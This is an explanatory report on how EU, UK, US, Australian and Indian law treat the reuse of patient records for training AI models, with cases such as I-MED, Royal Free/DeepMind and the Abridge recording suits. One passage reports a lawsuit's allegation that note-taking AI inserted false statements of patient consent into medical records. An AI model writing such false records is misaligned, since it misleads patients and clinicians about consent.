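# Care Use and Secondary Reuse of Sensitive Data in AI Development

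## Care, reuse and the path from a patient record to a trained model

Hospitals and clinics collect data about people to treat them. The same data can later be used for other purposes, such as research, official statistics or training artificial intelligence (AI) models, and lawmakers in several countries have written separate rules for the two kinds of use. *Care use* (primary use, in EU law) is the use of a person's data to treat or care for that person. *Reuse* (secondary use) is any later use of the same data for another purpose. The distinction rests on an older principle of data protection law, *purpose limitation*, under which an organisation that collected data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one.

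Legislators have separated care use from reuse more fully for health data than for the sensitive data held by banks, schools and employers. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies one set of general rules to every sector. In 2025 the EU added a law for health alone, *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which sets up the European Health Data Space (EHDS). Raj (2026) explains in *Understanding the European Health Data Space* that the GDPR has no detailed mechanisms for exchanging and reusing health records across borders. The EHDS supplies them without replacing the GDPR. It has one chapter for care use and another for reuse, each with its own authorities and patient rights. The reuse rules apply only from 26 March 2029, according to *Health data holders and the European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation*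 (2025), a leaflet from SPMS, the shared-services agency of Portugal's health ministry, so no developer has yet trained a model under them.

### From the scan to the research dataset

Suppose a woman goes to hospital with a persistent cough. She has a chest scan, and software records her consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The doctor reads the scan, prescribes a drug and bills her insurer. All of this is care use of her data. The EU definition covers processing to "assess, maintain or restore" her health, as well as the social, administrative and reimbursement services that go with treatment.

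Some months later the hospital checks the quality of its care. A second radiologist rereads a batch of old scans, hers among them, and counts the tumours that colleagues missed. This is the first point at which a lawyer could find a new use of her data, depending on the country. In the United States, the federal health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, count quality assessment among a hospital's "health care operations", which, like treatment and payment, need no permission from the patient. According to the text on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, generalizable knowledge must not be the primary purpose of any study that results. The EHDS, by contrast, lists the quality and safety of healthcare among its purposes for reuse, and only public bodies may obtain data for that purpose. A hospital probably doesn't have to seek permission under the EHDS before auditing its own scans,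 because the procedure is for applicants who want data through a public authority. It would more likely have to justify the audit under the GDPR and national law.

The recording of her consultation sits on the servers of the company that makes the note-taking software. Whether that is a new use depends on who decides its purpose. Under the GDPR, a *controller* decides why and how to process data, and a *processor* acts on the controller's behalf, according to ISW Legal's *Article 4 — Definitions*. As long as the vendor stores the recording and drafts notes on the hospital's instructions, the hospital is the controller, the vendor is a processor, and the purpose is still her care. HIPAA has a comparable role, the "business associate", for outside firms that handle patient data for a hospital. The definition, in the edition at govinfo (2018), covers work such as billing, claims processing,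 data analysis and quality assurance. If the vendor keeps the recording to improve its own speech recognition, it is choosing the purpose itself, and a new use begins even though the same company still holds the file.

Next the hospital copies her scan and note into a dataset for research, which is clearly a change of purpose. HIPAA, as reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. Under this definition and the rule on quality assessment, a quality check and a research project may involve the same scans and even the same statistics, and the distinction depends on what the hospital mainly wanted to find out.

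Before it shares the dataset, the hospital will usually alter the records, and how far it goes decides which rules apply.

- *Pseudonymised data* is data whose direct identifiers the hospital has replaced with codes. Under the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), nobody should be able to attribute such data to a person without additional information, which the hospital must keep separately and protect. For the hospital, which holds the list of codes, the woman's record remains personal data. Pseudonymisation lowers the risk that someone will connect the record with her, but the link can persist, as Thomas Helbing's *Pseudonymization (Article 4(5) GDPR)* puts it, citing a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice.
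- *Anonymised data* is data from which nobody could identify an individual by means they are reasonably likely to use. The GDPR does not apply to it at all.

The difference matters for AI because developers often want to link a scan to the diagnosis the same patient received three years later, and they usually do so with a code. Under the EHDS, the authority that provides data must supply it in anonymised form wherever that would serve the applicant's purpose. An applicant who needs pseudonymised data must show why, and even then the authority or a trusted third party keeps the means of reversing the codes.

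### From the dataset to the weights

A developer now trains a model on the dataset. The EHDS lists the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms" under scientific research, so in EU terms this is clearly reuse.

A model of this kind is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers, its *weights*. The developer's program takes one example, say the woman's scan and the radiologist's finding, runs the scan through the calculation and compares the output with the finding. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next patient. Her scan changes the weights, but no step copies it into the model. Models of whole medical histories are trained the same way, with the next entry in the chart as the right answer. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the records-software company Epic built from a pool of de-identified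 records of more than 300 million patients. It has about 4.3 billion weights, and one pass through the data took 320 billion tokens (coded events and parts of events), or roughly 75 for every weight. At that ratio the weights cannot hold a copy of the charts. Over so many people, the model reduces its error most by capturing patterns that patients share, for instance that a certain laboratory result tends to come before a certain diagnosis.

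An average of 75 tokens per weight does not protect every patient, though. If a record is unusual, or the dataset is small, fitting that one record can be an easy way to reduce the error, and the weights then retain information about that patient. Researchers call this *memorisation*. It is hard to tell from medical knowledge, since a model can complete a chart correctly from general patterns alone. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) found weak signs of memorisation in a model trained on 228,508 patients and near-perfect recall in one they deliberately overfitted on 1,000. *Membership inference* tests for memorisation. Someone who already has the woman's record gives it to the model and checks whether the model predicts it better than comparable records from outside the training data. If so, they guess that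 her record was in the training set. That guess can hurt her, because membership in a dataset drawn from an HIV clinic reveals a diagnosis. It can also help her if she refused reuse and wants to know whether her refusal was respected. Developers can protect patients during training with *differential privacy*, typically by capping how far any one patient's data can change the weights and adding random noise. A model trained with her record is then almost the same as one trained without it, which limits what anyone can learn from the model about her in particular. The model can still learn about people like her, and the noise usually reduces its accuracy.

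Finally, the developer sends the weights to a second hospital, where they help to read another patient's scan. For that patient, this is care use. Whether it is also a use of the woman's data depends on what the weights retain. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, addressed this question in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The board considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so authorities must judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant.

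If the model passes that test, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and in the board's view this holds even where the developer broke the law in training it. If it fails, the second hospital is processing personal data about the first hospital's patients, and the authorities should ask whether the second hospital properly checked that the developer had obtained the data lawfully. However, the board did not analyse the GDPR's special rules for sensitive categories of data, which include medical records.

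Weights trained on one hospital's patients can already be useful to staff at another. In August 2025, the pool behind Epic's model held records from 310 health systems. That month, *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) described a predecessor of the model, trained on 118 million patients. Only health systems that contribute data get access to the pool and the applications built on it. Since February 2026, researchers at participating organisations have also had access to an earlier series of models.

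### Who decides, what the decision limits, and who could check

Legislators can authorise reuse in three main ways. With *consent*, someone asks the patient beforehand, and under the GDPR her agreement must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. This standard is hard to meet when nobody at the time of the scan knows which models a developer will want to train five years later. With an *opt-out*, reuse goes ahead unless she objects, so it is up to her to find out about it. With a *permit*, a public authority decides on each application.

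The EHDS combines permits with an opt-out. A national authority, the *health data access body*, issues a *data permit* naming the purpose, the people with access and the duration, and patients may opt out at any time without giving a reason. Opting out does not affect permits already issued, so a patient who opts out after a developer has received its permit stays in that developer's dataset. The EHDS does not govern reuse that organisations arrange by contract among themselves, so a hospital and a developer that make their own agreement are outside the permit system but still subject to the GDPR.

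An organisation may also try to avoid the need for authorisation by altering the data until privacy law no longer covers it. I-MED, Australia's largest radiology chain, did this in a case close to the path above. It gave patient scans and reports to Annalise.ai, a joint venture it had formed with an AI company, to train a diagnostic model. Between April 2020 and January 2022 it shared fewer than 30 million imaging studies and a similar volume of reports. Nobody notified the patients or asked for their consent. Without consent, Australian law lets a company use sensitive information for a secondary purpose only under an exception. One exception covers a purpose directly related to the original one, if the patient would reasonably expect the use. I-MED did not rely on this exception and argued instead that the data was no longer personal information. The Office of the Australian Information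 Commissioner agreed and closed its inquiries without further action (*Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*). The commissioner accepted that some risk of re-identification remained and that a very small number of records had been shared with personal details still in them.

The case raises three questions to ask of any regime for reuse: who decides, what the decision limits, and who can check. In Australia, I-MED decided, on its own reading of the law. Its contract barred Annalise.ai from making the patients identifiable or passing the data on, and required it to store the data securely and report any personal details it received by mistake. The four duties the regulator listed all concern the data, not what anyone may do with the trained model. The patients could not check because they did not know their data was being reused. The regulator began its inquiries after press reports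 in September 2024, more than two and a half years after the last transfer. Its staff examined samples of the data and found nothing identifying.

Outsiders would have more information under the EHDS. Access bodies must publish every application, and every permit or refusal with reasons within 30 working days. They must also disclose who received access to which datasets and for what purpose. A journalist or patient group could use these records to learn what a developer had permission to do. To learn what the developer actually did, they would need someone with access to the computing environment's logs or to the model itself.

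## When a new use counts as compatible with care

Outside the EHDS permit system, a European hospital that wants to reuse its own records, or share them under a contract, has to justify the new use under the GDPR. Showing that the new purpose is compatible with the old one is only one of several steps. Health data also needs a legal ground of its own, which is easy to overlook.

### The steps of the GDPR test

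The purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires an organisation to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", but it forbids only later uses that are incompatible with those purposes. So a hospital does not have to name every later use when it admits a patient, as long as each one is compatible with the original purposes.

Article 6(4) explains how to judge closeness. The hospital can skip the comparison if the patient consents to the new purpose, or if an EU or national law authorises it. Otherwise it must consider at least five things:

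- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the patient
- the nature of the data, with particular attention to sensitive kinds such as health data
- the possible consequences for the patient
- the safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation

The regulation attaches no weights to these factors, so two careful lawyers can disagree about the same project.

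Next the hospital needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as a task in the public interest. Article 9 also prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. The usual exception for care, Article 9(2)(h), covers diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services. The processing must be based on a law or a contract with a health professional, and the people handling the data must owe a duty of secrecy. The exception for research, Article 9(2)(j), applies only if an EU or national law permits the research and protects the patients. Hospitals in Munich and Milan may therefore face different rules for the same project.

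Article 89 requires safeguards for research, especially to ensure that researchers use no more data than they need. If they can reach their goal without identifying anyone, they must do it that way.

### The presumption in favour of research

Under Article 5(1)(b), reuse for scientific research doesn't count as incompatible with the original purpose, provided the Article 89 safeguards are in place, so the hospital can skip the five-factor comparison. Because a great deal of AI development could be described as research, much depends on whose work qualifies.

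On 15 April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a draft for public consultation, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, which lists six factors for deciding whether a project is scientific research. The project follows a systematic method, keeps to the ethical standards of its field, and produces results that the researchers share and others can check. Qualified people carry it out independently. It aims to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and it could contribute something new. If a project meets all six factors, the organisation may presume that it is research. If it misses some, the organisation has to show why it still counts as research. Companies can qualify, and so can projects with a commercial aim.

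One of the board's worked examples comes close to AI training, which has no section of its own. A start-up wants to study bias in generative AI models. It teams up with a university, wins a grant that requires established methods and public results, passes an ethics review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. This is research, even if the start-up later uses the findings commercially. In a contrasting example, an online retailer's own marketing staff analyse its customers' purchases to plan its marketing and share the results with nobody, so the analysis isn't research.

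A company that trains a diagnostic product on hospital records falls between the start-up and the retailer. Its claim to be doing scientific research is good if it has a protocol, an ethics review, independent scientists and results that others can examine, and poor if it improves the product in-house and publishes nothing. The EHDS names algorithm training as a form of scientific research, but developers relying on the GDPR have to show that each project qualifies.

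In its response to the draft, CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, argued that EU law already defines research broadly, and asked the board to explain more fully how its guidelines and the EHDS fit together. The last of the six factors is also hard to apply, since a hospital lawyer is poorly placed to judge whether a study could contribute something new. But if a developer only had to call its work research, the presumption would cover nearly any model.

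#### What the presumption leaves open

The shortcut removes only the compatibility test. The EDPB treats lawfulness as a separate question, so the hospital must still check its legal basis. It can often keep its original basis if that was, for example, public interest, but often can't if it was consent or a legal obligation, because the new project may go beyond what the patient agreed to or what the law required. The hospital must also find an Article 9 exception that suits research and meet any extra national conditions on health data.

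The presumption also covers sharing. If a hospital passes records to a company for the company's own research, neither has to run the compatibility test, though each needs its own legal grounds.

The presumption of compatibility applies only when the new use is research. An organisation that collected data for research and now wants it for something else must assess the new use against the five factors. If a company trains a model in a genuine research project and then sells it, the sale probably counts as a further use that the presumption doesn't cover, unless the weights are anonymous in the sense of the board's 2024 opinion.

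The hospital must tell patients about the new use early enough for them to react before it starts. If it has lost their contact details and can't reasonably recover them, it should inform them through websites, posters in clinics or patient associations. Patients may also object where the hospital relies on public interest or legitimate interests. The hospital can refuse if it strictly needs the data for a public-interest task. That assessment takes into account the number of people in the dataset, so a team with records from 200,000 patients will struggle to show that it needs any one patient's.

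#### Consent to an area of research

A hospital can also ask patients in advance for consent to reuse their data. Because it usually can't name future projects, the EDPB accepts "broad consent" to an area of research, like oncology. Consent to "scientific research" without further detail is too vague. The hospital has to make up for the missing detail with safeguards, such as a website that describes each project, an independent committee or an expiry date. It can't make treatment depend on consent to unrelated research.

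In the board's example, several university hospitals ask patients to share their treatment data across a range of named medical disciplines. An ethics committee approves every project. The hospitals collect new data for five years and then have to ask again. If a later project falls outside the area, or outside what patients would reasonably expect, the researchers must seek fresh consent. The board calls this "dynamic consent".

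Under these rules, consent to oncology research would probably cover training a model to find tumours on scans, if the training itself is research. It would be a stretch to rely on that consent for a model of whole medical histories like Epic's, which predicts every kind of diagnosis. Hospitals can reduce this problem by defining the research area very broadly, but then patients learn little more than they would from the word "research".

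### A hard case: tuning a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose a hospital has bought software that estimates each inpatient's risk of sepsis from vital signs and blood tests, and alerts a nurse when the risk is high. The vendor trained the model on patients elsewhere, and it raises too many false alarms at this hospital. The hospital takes three years of its own records, marks the patients who developed sepsis, and adjusts the model's weights until the alerts fit its patients better.

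Running the alert on a current patient is care, and Article 9(2)(h) of the GDPR covers it. Tuning the alert on old records is harder to describe as care, because the patients in those records have gone home or died, and adjusting the weights treats none of them. (The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, though national confidentiality rules may.) Future patients will benefit from the tuning, but the same is true of most medical research, and if that benefit were enough to make a use count as care, there would be little distinction left between care and reuse.

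**Quality improvement.** This description fits the project better. Article 9(2)(h) extends to managing health services, and the GDPR's introductory recitals mention quality control in that context. Quality improvement is not presumed compatible, so unless a national law covers the project, the hospital has to work through the five factors. The project is closely linked to care, and patients would probably not be surprised that the hospital they trusted learns from its own mistakes. Health data requires caution, but the consequences for former patients are slight, and the hospital can replace names with codes and keep the work on its own servers. On these facts, the project should count as compatible with care.

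The hospital's data scientists might instead write a research protocol to test whether local tuning reduces deaths, get ethical approval and publish the result. The presumption of compatibility then applies, so the hospital does not need to make the five-factor comparison. But it does need a national research law under Article 9(2)(j) or the patients' explicit consent, and it must meet Article 89.

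**Product development.** If the vendor uses the records, or a tuned model that still contains personal data, to improve the version it sells to other hospitals, it becomes a controller because it is choosing the purpose. Unless its work meets the board's test for research, it has to argue compatibility, and its case is weak because the patients have no relationship with it. Even if it shows compatibility, it may still fail to meet Article 9, which has no equivalent to the legitimate interests a company can rely on under Article 6. Article 9's public health exception mentions the quality and safety of medical devices but again depends on a specific law. In practice the vendor would need such a law, explicit consent or properly anonymised data.

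| Reading | Compatibility with care | Ground for using health data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | Same purpose, no test | Article 9(2)(h), treatment |
| Quality improvement | Five-factor test, likely to pass | Article 9(2)(h), managing health services |
| Research | Presumed | Article 9(2)(j) with a national or EU law, or explicit consent |
| Product development | Five-factor test, likely to fail | Explicit consent or a specific law |

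The last three rows may involve identical records and calculations. They differ in who decides, what that party plans to do with the result and whether it shares the result. The classification is therefore hard to check from outside, and it can change over time. If a hospital tunes the alert for its own wards and licenses the tuned model to the vendor a year later, it moves from the second row to the last, unless the model is anonymous.

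Quality improvement seems the most natural of the three readings that fit tuning, as long as the model stays in the hospital. A hospital that relies on this reading should write down its purpose before tuning starts, because it will be tempted to choose the most convenient one afterwards.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

A British hospital group faced a very similar question in 2015. The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust agreed to give DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app to warn clinicians of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood tests and did not learn from the records. The agreement became widely known in April 2016, when *New Scientist* published its details.

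The trust relied on the British rule on *direct care*. UK clinicians owe patients a common-law duty of confidentiality, separate from data protection law. They may share identifiable information for a patient's own care on implied consent, because she would expect them to. Direct care includes some quality work, such as local clinical audit by the team that treats her. For other purposes, a hospital generally needs her explicit consent or special legal approval.

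DeepMind and the trust justified the scale of the transfer by arguing that any former patient might come back as an emergency, and the app would then need the patient's earlier blood results to spot a change. But in the early phase the trust was using the records to test whether Streams worked safely, before clinicians relied on it. In February 2017 Fiona Caldicott, then England's National Data Guardian, an adviser on the use of health information, told the trust that the purpose of the transfer had been testing rather than direct care, and that patients would not reasonably have expected it.

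In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998, the law before the GDPR. The trust had not adequately told patients that it would use their records in a test, and it had not shown that the test needed 1.6 million records. The regulator treated the trust as the controller and DeepMind as its processor, so the finding was against the trust. It did not fine the trust, but the trust had to commit to establishing a proper legal basis for any future trials, assessing the privacy risks and commissioning an audit. The trust kept using Streams, and in 2018 the law firm that did the audit concluded that its use of the app was lawful.

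A former patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of everyone whose records they had received. The High Court struck out the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. A representative claim of this kind has to be viable for every member of the group on the facts they all share. Some patients' records might have contained very little, or nothing they had kept private, so the judges held that the group had no viable claim. No court decided whether testing Streams was direct care.

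The regulator's decision still bears on the sepsis alert, because testing a tool on past patients' data is a separate use from care, even if the tool is meant for care and later used for it. The regulator faulted the trust over software that learned nothing from the data. If DeepMind had been training a model, the argument for direct care would have been weaker still.

### India's closed list

The GDPR lets a hospital assess whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) compares the GDPR with other countries' laws, including India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, which takes a narrower approach. Under the Act, an organisation needs the person's consent for a specified purpose or must rely on one of the "legitimate uses" in Section 7. The Act has no general compatibility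 test and no exception for an organisation's legitimate interests.

The entries in Section 7 include state benefits and services, court orders, disasters and employment. Two entries concern medicine directly. A hospital may process data without consent to respond to a medical emergency that threatens someone's life or health, and to provide treatment during an epidemic or another threat to public health. Another entry covers data that a person volunteers for a particular purpose without objecting to its use. In the Act's example, a customer gives a pharmacy her details and asks for a receipt by text message, and the pharmacy may use the details to send it.

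Nothing on the list resembles tuning a sepsis alert. An Indian hospital could treat an unconscious patient under the emergency entry, but it would need her consent to reuse her record for quality improvement.

However, the Act exempts processing from this list if it is necessary for research or statistics, provided the organisation follows government standards and doesn't use the data to make decisions about the particular person. A hospital could try to present the tuning as research and point out that the finished model makes decisions about other patients. India therefore avoids disputes over compatibility, but not over what counts as research. The main duties, including the consent rule, apply only from May 2027 under the timetable the government set in November 2025, so there is no enforcement record yet.

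### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU may loosen its rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission presented the package as saving €5 billion by 2029. Two parts matter most for the reuse of health data.

The Commission proposed a new definition of personal data, under which information would not count as personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the individual. A vendor that received coded hospital records without the key could have argued that the GDPR, including purpose limitation and Article 9, did not apply to its use of them. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions,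 warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

The member states' governments, meeting as the Council of the EU, opposed the new definition from February 2026 and kept the existing one in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October. They added an article on pseudonymisation instead. According to a Council note, the article is meant to help organisations comply while leaving its interpretation to the independent data protection authorities. The vendor can still make a weaker version of its argument, because the EU's Court of Justice accepted in a 2025 judgment, which the EDPB cites in its research guidelines, that coded data may not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

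The other part concerns AI training. The Commission proposed an Article 88c, which would recognise developing and operating AI as a legitimate interest. It also proposed an Article 9(2)(k), an exception for sensitive data that turns up incidentally in training, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains. The governments at first rejected Article 88c in their draft of 15 April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

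By October they had moved back towards the Commission's position. White reports that their position clarifies the legal ground for AI training and allows the use of sensitive data in training, with safeguards. The Austrian privacy group noyb wrote in *AI* (2026) that the change would create "massive loopholes for AI".

The proposed changes may affect hospital records less than the dispute suggests. Article 88c would supply a legal basis under Article 6, which is rarely the obstacle for health data. The Commission's Article 9(2)(k) would help a developer that scrapes the web and accidentally collects some medical details. A sepsis dataset consists of health data by design, so the vendor in the example above would still need consent or a specific law. The result would be very different if the final text lets developers use sensitive data deliberately, so the wording of that exception deserves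 more attention than the rest of the AI provisions.

The research presumption would stay much as it is. The *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft from the Council of the EU, repeats that organisations need not apply the Article 6(4) test for research. The governments' first draft also dropped a new definition of scientific research. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

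None of this was law by late 2026. The European Parliament had yet to agree its position, and negotiations with the governments can't begin until it does. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments proposed by its members. *Digital Omnibus*, an article from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, describes a pause in the talks after a split inside the largest party group, the European People's Party. Hospitals and developers still have to apply the existing test when planning a project.

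## AI products in the clinic that also collect training data

A US hospital that wants to tune its sepsis alert has an easier legal task than a European one because the HIPAA Privacy Rule has no equivalent of the GDPR's compatibility test. The rule sorts uses of patient records into categories, some of which require the patient's signed permission, called an *authorization*. Most clinical AI comes from outside companies, and the rule gives them a way to turn care records into training data without asking the patients.

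### Treatment, payment, operations and research

The HIPAA Privacy Rule applies to health insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and care providers who bill electronically. They can use or disclose records for treatment, payment and health care operations without patient authorization, according to D3Rx's *HIPAA Treatment, Payment, and Operations (45 CFR 164.506)*.

Treatment means providing, coordinating or managing care, including consultations and referrals between providers. Payment means obtaining or providing reimbursement, and in the text that Bricker Graydon reproduces, it must relate to the person who received the care. Operations concern the institution rather than one patient. Besides the quality assessment described earlier, they include developing clinical guidelines, evaluating outcomes and improving patient safety. A hospital that tunes its sepsis alert mainly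 to improve its own care can therefore treat the project as operations, without having to tell patients about that specific project.

Research needs more. Under the text in HHS's *HIPAA Administrative Simplification* (2013), a compilation by the Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the rule, the hospital has three main options:

- It can get an authorization that describes the information, the recipients and the purpose, and says when the permission ends.
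- It can ask an ethics or privacy board to waive authorization. The board must find that the privacy risk is minimal and that the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver and the records.
- It can share a "limited data set", which omits names, record numbers and other direct identifiers but keeps dates and postcodes. The recipient has to promise not to identify anyone.

A waiver suits a study of old records because contacting 200,000 former patients is rarely practicable. Researchers may therefore train a model on a patient's record without her knowledge, even in the category with the strictest conditions.

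Selling identifiable records generally requires authorization. Holland & Hart's *Use of PHI for Non-Patient Purposes* (2020), a law firm's note for healthcare organisations that want to make money from their data, warns of civil and criminal penalties for violations.

### What a vendor may do for itself

A vendor that acts as a hospital's business associate must sign a contract setting out what it may do with the records. With two exceptions, the contract can't permit anything that HIPAA would forbid the hospital to do itself. It may let the vendor use records for its own "proper management and administration" and combine records from several hospitals to produce analyses for those hospitals' operations, which is called data aggregation under HIPAA.

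Vendors could argue that improving their software is part of managing their business. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) found that the rule doesn't define "management" or "administration" and that HHS had published surprisingly little about them. The most relevant guidance it found was a reply to a comment about data mining, in which HHS agreed that vendors should use identifiable records only for the purposes in the contract. The vendors' reading would also allow too much, because nearly everything a software company does serves its business. Data aggregation is a better argument if the model goes back to the hospitals whose records trained it, but it is weak for a product that the vendor sells to everybody.

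A vendor can avoid this argument by de-identifying the records first. The rule protects information that identifies a patient, or that someone could reasonably use to identify her, and it stops applying once the data meets its de-identification standard. It also treats de-identification as part of health care operations, whoever will use the result, so that step doesn't require the patient's permission either.

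A vendor may de-identify a hospital's records only if their contract allows it, because HHS counts de-identification as a use of the records. HHS gave this explanation in answer to a question about health information organisations, reproduced in Accountable's *May a health information organization (HIO), acting as a business associate*. Once the records are de-identified, the vendor may use the data for any purpose, subject to other laws. A sample clause in Law Insider's *Common use of De-Identification Clause in Contracts* lets the vendor de-identify "any and all" of the hospital's protected records. According to Relias Media's *HIPAA Regulatory Alert*, most healthcare organisations would only have to change a line in an agreement to permit de-identification.

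A clause that lets the vendor de-identify patient records matters more for AI training than anything else in the contract. Without it, the vendor must return or destroy the records when the contract ends, if feasible, and must show HHS, though not patients, how it used them. With it, the vendor can build a separate de-identified dataset that carries neither duty, and can pass that dataset to a developer who has never dealt with the hospital. HHS states in *If a CSP receives and maintains only information that has been de-identified* that a cloud company holding only such data is not a business associate.

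| AI use of the records | HIPAA category | Patient's authorization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software drafts the note of today's visit | Treatment or operations | Not needed |
| Software suggests billing codes for the visit | Payment | Not needed |
| Hospital tunes an alert to improve its own care | Operations | Not needed |
| Hospital team studies the tuning for publication | Research | Needed, unless a board waives it or the team uses a limited data set |
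| Vendor trains its own product on identifiable records | None that clearly fits | Probably needed |
| Vendor trains its own product on de-identified records | Outside the rule | Not needed |

### Two ways to de-identify a record

The simpler method, known as *safe harbor*, requires the organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifier. It removes names and places smaller than a state, although it may keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It keeps only the year from dates directly related to the patient and puts all ages over 89 into one group. It also removes phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses and seven other kinds of number, such as social security, medical record and device numbers. The remaining identifiers are web addresses, IP addresses, full-face photographs, biometric identifiers including voice prints, and any other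 unique number, characteristic or code. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from the remaining data.

The alternative is *expert determination*. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge analyses the data and concludes that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is "very small", even if the recipient combines the data with other information they could reasonably obtain. The expert must document the methods and results. The rule sets no numerical threshold for the risk, and it doesn't require experts to be licensed or anyone to file the analysis with HHS or show it to patients.

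Safe harbor is easy to apply to a spreadsheet, but it removes details a model needs. Without exact dates, a developer can't tell whether a fever came two days or two months before a sepsis diagnosis. Relias Media makes a similar point about age and location. An expert may approve a dataset that keeps such details in altered form, for example with all of one patient's dates shifted by the same number of days. Large training datasets are therefore likely to depend on an expert's judgment, which outsiders rarely see.

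Either method allows the organisation to attach a code for re-identifying records later, provided it doesn't derive the code from information about the patient or disclose how to reverse it. In Europe, such a dataset would often still be pseudonymised personal data, at least for the hospital, so a dataset that is free of privacy rules in Ohio can be subject to the GDPR in Munich.

Conversations are harder to de-identify than spreadsheets. A patient may tell her doctor that she has slept badly since her husband's funeral on 4 March, or that she runs the only bakery in her village. Software has to find such remarks in running speech, and some match no obvious entry on the list. It is also unclear whether an ordinary voice recording counts as a voice print, so a cautious vendor would train on transcripts rather than audio.

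### Tools that record the consultation

These rules now apply in ordinary examination rooms because clinicians increasingly use software to write their notes. Abridge, a Pittsburgh company, makes one of the best-known products. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed for three California patients, describes how it works. The clinician starts the app on a phone or tablet, and it records the whole conversation. The audio goes to external servers, where the system transcribes it and drafts a note for the patient's record.

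Under HIPAA, the hospital needs no patient authorization to have a vendor record and document visits, because documentation is part of care and the vendor acts as the hospital's business associate. If the contract also lets the vendor de-identify the conversations, the vendor may train on the de-identified versions. A patient who agrees to the recording has no reason to know about that clause.

HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so those who object have mostly turned to other laws. The California complaint cites state recording and medical confidentiality laws and the Federal Wiretap Act. The possible damages are large when multiplied across a health system: $5,000 per violation under the state's recording law, $1,000 per patient for negligent release of medical information, and up to $10,000 under the federal act.

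#### Sharp HealthCare

The first of these suits over Abridge to attract wide attention was filed in late November 2025, when Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in state court. According to *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025), Saucedo learned of the recording by reading the notes of a July appointment. The notes said he had been told about the recording and had consented. He says neither was true and alleges that Abridge inserted such statements automatically. He also says the clinic apologised and told him the file could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month.

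His lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. They want damages, corrected records and an order against using the tool without proper consent. Sharp has not publicly answered the allegations. In a newspaper report carried by ArcaMax, it said that safety and privacy were its top priorities and that it could not comment on pending litigation. The suit seeks class-action status and was still open in April 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*. EMARKETER also notes that Abridge's website offers clinicians a script for requesting consent. The suit alleges that the clinic did not ask for permission and that the software recorded consent anyway.

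Deleting the audio after a month would limit the risk of a leak, but would not affect a de-identified copy the vendor had already made or a model it had already trained. The reports of Saucedo's claims cover recording and disclosure, not training.

#### Sutter Health and MemorialCare

Training comes up in the April 2026 California complaint against Sutter Health and MemorialCare. The plaintiffs allege, "upon information and belief", that Abridge's handling of the recordings may involve access for troubleshooting, quality assurance and "model improvement". This means they suspect it and hope to find out in the litigation. They have not sued Abridge by name. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that another group of patients sued over AI recording in Pennsylvania in November 2026, this time under state wiretapping law.

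#### Dayton Children's Hospital

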